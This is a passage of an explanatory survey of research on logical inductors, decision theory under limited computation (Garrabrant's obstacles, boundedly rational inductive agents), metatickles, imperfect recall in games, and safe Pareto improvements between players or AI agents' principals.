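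The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 and sell it at 60, making 20 cents each time without ever holding more than one share. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability, with theorems at 1 and refutable sentences at 0. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. If its price sank towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on, and own any number of shares for at most $1 in total. There would always be a plausible world in which they all paid out.

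Convergence to 1 on theorems is easy to achieve, since a reasoner could price every sentence at 0 and change the price to 1 when a proof appears. What distinguishes logical inductors is that they anticipate proofs. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be theorems that an efficient program can write down one after another, however long their proofs are. The result called provability induction is that

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

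The price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proof won't arrive for another million days. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers all inputs. The sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, but checking it means running the program. If these sentences kept selling for less than 95 cents, a trader could buy one, wait for the proof, collect at least 5 cents of profit and buy another. This trader doesn't need to know that the pattern will continue. The firm includes every efficient trader, so one of them bets that it will. Garrabrant and colleagues compared the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

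A related theorem in the preprint gives the expected answer for digits of π that are hard to predict. A trader with polynomial time can compute the nth digit by day n, so a logical inductor would learn those digits themselves. MIRI therefore used the digit at position Ackermann(n, n), which grows too fast for any such trader to compute the digit in time. Suppose a tenth of these digits are 7s, with no pattern an efficient trader can find, and the market prices "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader can sell one share, wait until the deductive process settles it, then sell the next. It gains 30 cents on nine shares out of ten and loses 70 cents on the other, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. The market can avoid this loss only if its price tends to 10 cents.

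Logical inductors can also price sentences about their own prices. For a given number p, let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p. This resembles the liar paradox, "this sentence is false". With p = 0.8, a share is worth $1 if the price is below 80 cents, so traders buy, and nothing if the price is 80 cents or more, so traders sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, no price would balance the orders. Traders' orders must vary continuously with the price, which rules out such a switch, and Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of χₙ on day n tends to p. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on, and the sentences look about 80% likely to be true.

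The fourth result, self-trust, concerns a reasoner's opinion of its own future beliefs. By Löb's theorem, a consistent proof system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Logical inductors have a probabilistic substitute, which is roughly

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

If a logical inductor learns that it will later be more than 95% confident of φ, it becomes at least about 95% confident now. This is a stronger condition than requiring its current probability to equal the average probability it expects to have later. A reasoner could meet that weaker condition without trusting its future beliefs. For example, it could give φ a probability of 50% and expect to discover the truth tomorrow and then believe the opposite. The average probability it expects to have tomorrow would still be 50%.

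The formula as written above is false for liar-type sentences. If φ is the claim that its own later probability will be below p, then learning that this probability will be above p shows that φ is false. The actual theorem avoids this problem by giving the reasoner only approximate information about the later probability of φ.

### The Liverpool version and MIRI's other venues

The TARK paper is an abridgement of the September 2016 preprint, which is well over a hundred pages long. It leaves out the full proofs and the construction of a logical inductor, and refers readers to the preprint for them. The preprint lists seventeen properties that people have wanted in a reasoner of this kind and claims that logical inductors have twelve of them. The TARK paper lists only those twelve.

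MIRI (2017) reported the presentation in one line of its August research updates. In an online discussion among effective altruists, a commenter considered TARK a reasonable fit for the paper and "a respectable though not a top conference". He was replying to someone who had been looking for peer-reviewed work by MIRI and hadn't known about the paper.

MIRI published its technical work from these years in scattered places. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar published a paper on software that reasons about its own proofs in the proceedings of Interactive Theorem Proving 2015 in Nanjing. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes three reviews of this paper. The external reviewer found it exceptionally well written and guessed that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.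 Two internal reviewers doubted that it would matter for AI safety, because they expected advanced systems to reason mainly by heuristics. According to a response to the reviews, also published by Open Philanthropy, Fallenstein and Nate Soares had a peer-reviewed paper at a 2014 conference on artificial general intelligence. Other work came out as MIRI technical reports or on a web forum for agent foundations.

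Philosophy journals were harder to get into than TARK. One journal's editors rejected a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares on functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee described recommending major revisions, but the paper had already been revised once and still had serious problems.

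### Speed, resources and impossible suppositions

Garrabrant and colleagues listed several drawbacks themselves. Their theorems describe what happens eventually but give no useful guarantee of when. On day 17, a logical inductor might still price "A and B" at 12 cents and B alone at 1 cent, although "A and B" can't be more probable than B.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved in the preprint that no algorithm can fully remove this weakness. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price must stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. Anyone could then test whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price is ever outside the margin after the calculated day. The price of a non-theorem converges to less than $1, so it would eventually fail this check.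 The test would therefore decide provability for every sentence, which no algorithm can do.

The algorithm also uses its resources inefficiently, and it doesn't select which questions to work on. An agent that urgently needs to know whether a bridge will hold can't direct the market's computation to that question.

The remaining difficulty is how to reason about counterpossibilities, which are suppositions that are logically impossible. A mathematician can sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, even though in logic everything follows from a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues did not know whether logical inductors answer such questions well. The problem matters for choice because an agent may be a fixed program whose output is already determined. If the program will choose 5, then asking what would happen if it chose 10 is asking about a logical impossibility.

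### Two obstacles to making decisions

Three months before the Liverpool meeting, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) showed how this goes wrong. An agent can take 5, for a utility of 0.5, or 10, for a utility of 1, so it should take 10. It uses a logical inductor to estimate the expected utility of each action, conditional on taking it, and takes 5 only if the estimate for 5 is higher.

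But with at least one logical inductor, the agent takes 5 forever. Suppose one trader begins with most of the money in the market and uses it to hold the expected utility of taking 5 at about 0.5 and that of taking 10 at about 0. The agent therefore takes 5. The trader's bets about 5 were accurate, and its bets about 10 are void because the agent didn't take 10. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day.

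One repair is to make the agent explore. If the market gives either action a probability below some small ε, the agent takes that action. It then learns the payoff of taking 10, and in the long run it takes 5 at most a fraction ε of the time. However, occasional deliberate mistakes could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. Exploration also changes what the agent evaluates, because an action taken to explore may be less predictable than the same action taken for its expected utility.

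Garrabrant illustrated this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the inductor itself is the predictor. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent's utility is

A + 100 · P(A = 5),

where A is the amount it takes and P is the inductor's probability, on the same day, that it will take 5. An agent that reliably takes 5 gets about 105, and one that reliably takes 10 gets about 10. But the inductor can't foresee when the agent will explore, so P is the same whichever action exploration produces. In the agent's experience, 10 is always worth 5 more than 5 is. It learns to take 10 and loses the large reward. The agent uses the evidential rule, which normally recommends one box, but exploration has removed the correlation on which that recommendation depends. For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate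 it.

The second obstacle remains even when the predictor is powerful enough to foresee exploration. The agent sees a random bit b, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the predictor doesn't know. Its utility is

A + b · 100 · Q(A = 5 | b = 0),

where Q is the predictor's probability. The reward comes only when b is 1, and depends on what the predictor thinks the agent would have done if b had been 0. When b is 0, the agent has nothing to gain by taking 5, and when b is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done otherwise. It therefore always takes 10, for an average of 10. An agent that took 5 when b was 0 and 10 when b was 1 would get 5 half the time and 110 the other half, an average of 57.5.

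Garrabrant took this problem seriously. Poker players have similar reasons to play in ways that don't reveal their cards, and people who might one day have a secret have reason to act the same whether or not they have one. An agent that foresees the problem before learning b would also want to commit to taking 5 when b is 0, so it would prefer a different decision theory from its own. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory handles the case by choosing a policy based on the beliefs the agent had before it saw b. Garrabrant knew of no way to do this with a logical inductor, whose beliefs don't come from an initial set of probabilities it could return to.

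In a comment on the post, Sam Eisenstat wrote that an inductor modified to respect simple logical relations and give probability 1 to whatever has been proved would solve the first example. He added that the example was only an illustration. The difficult cases are those in which an agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalize from experience.

Attempts to overcome the obstacles followed quickly. Later posts that link to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* include "An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions" from May 2017, "Density Zero Exploration" from that August, and "A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration" from March 2018. Researchers were still citing the obstacles in 2024. By then TARK had published another approach to the first obstacle, the boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA), which has to keep testing any hypothesis that promises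 a higher reward than the agent expects to get.

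## Choice with limited computation, prediction and delegation, 2023 to 2025

Garrabrant's obstacles arose when an agent used a logical inductor's probabilities to make choices. At TARK 2023 in Oxford, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer presented *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, which leaves out the probabilities and sets a standard for the choices themselves. It starts from two problems that the standard theory of choice can't handle.

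In the first, an agent can take 0.6 for certain or the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under the standard theory, the agent should work out the digit and take it if it is 1. Probably no computer could do this, and most people would take the 0.6 because, to them, the digit is like a coin toss with an expected value of 0.5.

The second is the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Option a₀ pays 1/2. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this same problem, chooses a₀, and pays 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent knows what its program will choose. If the program will choose a₀, then a₁ is worth 1 and the agent should choose it instead. If the program will choose a₁, then a₁ is worth 0 and the agent should choose a₀. So no deterministic agent can both know what its options are worth and take the better one. Oesterheld and colleagues chose the offer for its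 simplicity and called it unrealistic, but games have the same features, because each player tries to predict the others and may gain by proving their predictions wrong.

### Promises and records

The theory concerns an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. In round t it chooses one of finitely many options, states an estimate eₜ of the reward it will get, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory never assigns a value to the options the agent didn't take.

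A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward hₜ. The agent considers a class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a time limit. To test a hypothesis in a given round, the agent must choose the recommended option and count the round as a test. The hypothesis's record is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over its tests, so it falls when rewards are lower than promised.

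A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** The average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds has a limit of at most 0, or stays below it, as T grows.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, its record in those rounds must fall towards minus infinity.

Together, these conditions determine how a BRIA chooses in the Adversarial Offer. Consider the hypothesis that always recommends a₀ and promises 1/2. Choosing a₀ gives exactly the promised reward, so the hypothesis's record is always 0, and a BRIA can estimate less than 1/2 only finitely many times. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must be at least 1/2 in the long run. Choosing a₁ always gives a reward of 0, so the share of rounds in which the agent chooses a₀ must tend to 100%.

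For the bet on π, suppose each round offers a new remote digit and a sure amount x. One hypothesis recommends the sure amount and promises x, which it always earns. Another recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of this second hypothesis pay 0.5 on average, which is more than it promised, so its record rises. The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least the larger of x and 0.5. It can earn that much only by taking the sure amount when x is above 0.5 and the digit when x is below, so it learns to take the sure 0.6.

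Coverage also removes Garrabrant's first obstacle, in which an agent took 5 forever because it never tried 10. A hypothesis that recommends taking 10 and promises a reward of 10 will outpromise such an agent in every round, so the agent has to test it and then receives the promised 10.

Oesterheld and colleagues showed why the theory can't drop the promises and have the agent follow whichever rule had the highest average reward in tests. Suppose that in each round the agent chooses from a set of numbers and receives the chosen number as its reward. It might test the rule "take the largest" mostly in rounds where every number is small, and a worse rule mostly in rounds with large numbers. The worse rule would then have the higher average. With promises, the agent instead compares each reward with what the rule predicted for that round.

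### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that BRIAs exist by constructing one from an auction. Each hypothesis starts with zero wealth and bids either the reward it promises or its wealth, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance each round, which can be 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n.

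Suppose there are only two hypotheses for the Adversarial Offer. The first recommends a₀ and promises 1/2, and the second recommends a₁ and promises 1. If the first wins the opening tie, the auction runs as follows.

| Round | Bid for a₀ | Bid for a₁ | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | a₀ | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | a₀ | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | a₀ | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | a₁ | 0 |
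| 6 | 0.50 | 0.05 | a₀ | 0.5 |
| 34 | 0.50 | 0.501 | a₁ | 0 |

After each defeat, the second hypothesis must accumulate its allowance again, and the allowance keeps shrinking, so it next wins in round 249 and then not until about round 1,840. In the first thousand rounds, the agent chooses a₁ three times and averages 0.4985.

Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to an unlimited amount over time, so even one that has always failed eventually gets another test. But the total paid out to all hypotheses in round n is only about 1.64/n. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, because no hypothesis can spend money it doesn't have. After a million rounds the allowances come to about 24, so the agent has overestimated by at most 0.000024 per round on average.

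### What BRIAs achieve

If a program can list the hypotheses and each runs within a given time limit, the auction can produce a BRIA that runs within that limit multiplied by a factor that grows arbitrarily slowly. It admits hypotheses gradually, so that only finitely many are active at once. But if the class contains every hypothesis that runs within the limit, the BRIA itself must exceed the limit, except in trivial cases. Otherwise one hypothesis could run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent doesn't choose, and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

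Oesterheld and colleagues then proved two lower bounds on rewards. If the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees at least Lₜ in each round, its long-run average reward is at least the average of Lₜ. An agent that can refuse bets therefore can't keep losing money to someone who offers it bad ones. The second bound covers options with pseudorandom payoffs, such as remote digits of π. If no efficient method can pick out in advance rounds whose payoffs differ on average from their stated means, the agent earns at least the average of those means.

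The first bound implies that BRIAs learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. With a perfect predictor, taking one box always pays $1,000,000, so a hypothesis can accurately promise that amount. The predictor must foresee the agent's tests as well as its usual choices, which it can do by running the auction, because the auction is deterministic. In Garrabrant's version of the problem, the predictor couldn't foresee exploration, and the agent learned to give up the large reward.

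### Cooperation is possible but not guaranteed

When two BRIAs play the same game repeatedly, each becomes part of the other's decision problem. The paper's folk theorem shows that, for any pattern of joint play that gives each player more than she could guarantee herself with a single fixed action, some pair of BRIAs will converge to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so two BRIAs can learn to cooperate almost all the time.

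The theorem also allows many other outcomes. Two BRIAs could defect in nearly every round, or one could always cooperate while the other defects 60% of the time, for average payoffs of 1.2 and 4.2 respectively. The definition of a BRIA does not favour cooperation over these outcomes.

The proof also relies on the two agents coordinating their tests. They cooperate in most rounds, but in a few they agree that one will test an action while the other responds in the way that is worst for the tester. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises more than the agent expects is therefore tested only when the opponent defects too, so it earns 1 each time and its record falls. This shows that a cooperating pair exists, but not that two agents built by different people would come to cooperate. A BRIA considers only the current round's reward, so the cooperation does not come from fear of later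 punishment, as it does in the usual theory of repeated games.

### The case against regret

Much of the research on learning from experience uses a different standard, which requires average regret to shrink to zero. Regret is how much more the agent would have received from an alternative. No deterministic agent can meet this standard in the Adversarial Offer, because whichever option it takes, the other would have yielded 1/2 more. An agent can meet it by randomizing in a way that its environment can't predict.

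Oesterheld and colleagues accepted that artificial agents can nearly always randomize in this way in practice, but objected to a theory of rationality that depends on it. They also argued that minimizing regret can mean minimizing reward. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes a₁ with probability p and otherwise takes a₂. The reward is 1/4 + p/2 for a₁ and p/4 more for a₂. The agent's regret is p²/4, which is lowest when it always takes a₂ and gets a reward of 1/4. If it always took a₁, its regret would be 1/4, but its reward would be 3/4.

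This argument won't persuade a causal decision theorist, who thinks a₂ is the right choice for the same reason that taking both boxes is right in Newcomb's problem. The objection to relying on randomness doesn't depend on that dispute.

The theory's guarantees hold only in the limit. A BRIA may bet badly on digits of π for a very long time, and the theory doesn't provide odds for a single bet on an unproved conjecture. Oesterheld and colleagues thought no theory could provide such odds. A BRIA also ignores how its current choice affects its later options. Garrabrant's second obstacle remains too, because a BRIA that has seen the random bit learns to take whichever option gives the higher reward in that round.

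The theory seems to have few direct successors so far. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) compares the theory with older learning systems in which rules bid for the right to act. It treats the BRIA criterion and the logical induction criterion as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that nobody can reliably beat a market.

### Deliberation and forgetting

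Two other papers from the Oxford meeting returned to older puzzles. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) examined an attempt to make evidential and causal decision theory agree, based on Ellery Eells's "metatickle" defence. According to this defence, a predictor can foresee my choice only through the beliefs and desires that produce it. If I already know those, my choice gives me no further evidence about the prediction, so even an evidential decision theorist should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

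Simon Huttegger turned this idea into a model of deliberation. As the agent deliberates, she leans towards whichever act currently looks better, and her probability for each state of the world depends less and less on which act she supposes she will choose. In Newcomb's problem, she always ends up taking both boxes.

Khan applied the model to the Death in Damascus problem. Death has an appointment with Tereza tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and reliably predicts where she will be. Surviving adds 10 to her utility, and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1.

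| Tereza's choice | Payoff if Death goes to Damascus | Payoff if Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | 0 | 10 |
| Fleeing | 9 | −1 |

Simple evidential theory recommends staying, because it avoids the cost of the journey. Simple causal theory gives no stable answer, and a more sophisticated version recommends fleeing with a probability slightly below one half. Let s be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if Tereza stays, and f the probability if she flees. Staying is worth 10s and fleeing is worth 9 − 10f, so the two options are equally good when s + f = 0.9.

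If deliberation moves s and f towards each other at the same rate, their sum never changes. Tereza ends up certain to stay if the sum started above 0.9 and certain to flee if it started below. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time in both cities, s = 0.01 and f = 0.99, so the sum is 1 and she stays. She reaches the sophisticated causal answer only from a special starting point, or if the two processes run at exactly the right relative speeds. Khan concluded that even Huttegger's version of the metatickle defence does not yet reconcile the two theories.

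Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, studied forgetting in games with several players. An influence diagram represents a game as a network of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what each player knows when she decides. Earlier work on these diagrams assumed that players remember enough of what they have seen and done. Fox and colleagues added players who forget what they chose and players who, like the absent-minded driver, forget whether they have chosen.

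Either kind of forgetting can leave a game without an equilibrium if players randomize separately at each decision. In one example, Alice and Bob play matching pennies, in which one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Bob has to submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day, but he forgets what he submitted, and he loses if the two moves he gives are different. If he tossed a coin each time, they would differ half the time, so he does best to choose the same side both times. Alice can then beat him, so he wants to switch to the other side.

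An equilibrium always exists if players can toss a coin once at the start and let it fix all their later decisions. This helps Bob but not the driver, who does better by tossing a new coin at each intersection. The results also apply to teams whose members can't communicate, since such a team acts like one forgetful player.

### Choosing a game without predicting its outcome

The folk theorem does not determine which of many outcomes two players will reach, and this is often true in game theory. At TARK 2025, Oesterheld and Conitzer considered someone who has to choose a game for others to play without being able to predict the result, in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*. For example, a friend might choose between letting Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving them $5 each. In Chicken, each player wants to dare while the other swerves, and both suffer if both dare,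 so the better choice depends on how Alice and Bob would play.

Some comparisons don't require a prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer used outcome correspondences, which are assumptions of the form "if the first game ends this way, the second will end in one of these ways". Two of them do most of the work:

- Removing an action that is always worse for a player than some other action doesn't change how people play.
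- People play two games in the same way if the games have the same structure, meaning that they differ only in the names of the actions and the scale on which each player's payoffs are measured.

One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is at least as good under every combination of outcomes that the assumptions allow. It is a safe Pareto improvement if "at least as good" means that no player is worse off.

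In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) gave an example in which Alice and Bob play Chicken, but Bob can also concede, which always gives him 0 and Alice 8. He never concedes, because swerving gives him at least 1. The table compares the game without this option to a replacement, listing Alice's payoff first.

| What the players do | Original | Replacement |
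|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Alice dares, Bob swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Alice swerves, Bob dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5, so the structure is the same. The first assumption implies that Bob's extra action makes no difference. The second implies that Alice and Bob will play the replacement just as they would have played the original. The change therefore can't leave either of them worse off, even if each expects to be the one who gets 5.

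The players need no outside money. They agree in advance what each result will commit them to, then each writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper. If Alice writes "dare" and Bob writes "swerve", Bob concedes in the real game and Alice pays him 3 of her 8. If both write "dare", they let chance decide between a real crash and both swerving. The crash has to remain possible because if daring were harmless, the game would have a different structure and they might both dare.

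The second assumption matters most. It is natural for players who maximize expected utility, since changing the scale of their payoffs doesn't affect which choices are best. But real people might dare more often if they lose 2 instead of 9 in a crash. Two players who would both have swerved in the original game, getting 3 each, could then crash and get −2 each.

### How hard it is to find safe improvements

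Deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete when there are many games and arbitrary correspondences between them. One permitted combination of outcomes in which the new game isn't better is enough to show that it is not a safe improvement, but confirming that it is one requires ruling this out for every combination, and no known method always does so quickly. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that the problem stays this hard even for games of limited size and for Pareto comparisons.

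Simple rules of inference run much faster. One rule combines a correspondence from game A to game B with one from B to C to give one from A to C. Another combines two correspondences between the same games by keeping only what both allow. But these rules can miss valid conclusions. Suppose four games each end in one of three colours, and no two may end in the same colour. All four games can't meet this condition, but any three can, so applying rules to three games at a time never reveals the contradiction. Oesterheld and Conitzer adapted this puzzle to construct a safe Pareto improvement that follows from consistent assumptions but can't be derived with the rules.

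The rules do yield every valid conclusion when the correspondences are "max-closed". This means that the outcomes of each game can be ranked so that, whenever a correspondence allows the pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), it also allows the pair made up of the higher-ranked x and the higher-ranked y. Both assumptions above have this property, as does the assumption that players who coordinate on the better of two equilibria will still do so after a change makes it more attractive. For assumptions like these, a computer can find the safe improvements among a finite list of games in polynomial time.

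### Making the commitments credible

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022 for people who send representatives to play a game for them. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents this as the question of whether the principals of AI agents can change the agents' actions and incentives so that no principal does worse, without predicting how the agents will play. In the 2022 scheme, each side had to instruct its representative to pursue altered goals, which is hard for the other side to check.

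*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards by watching what the players do. The written game of dare and swerve is one example. Players can also promise not to use certain actions, but deciding whether any such promise would be a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete. For written games whose results can stand for lotteries over real outcomes, the corresponding question is solvable in polynomial time.

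The 2026 paper added payments between players, as in the example with Bob's concession, and contracts with outsiders. In Chicken without the option to concede, the players' payoffs total −18 in a crash and 6 in every other outcome. The players can sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both write "dare". If both do, they avoid the real crash, pay the outsider the 24 they have saved, and bear the same losses as if they had crashed. If each dares with probability 1/6, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, the contract is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and the players split the price.

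Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the methods other than outside contracts on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Written games with payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common and larger than earlier methods did. They also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, since a game often has several and the players may prefer different ones.
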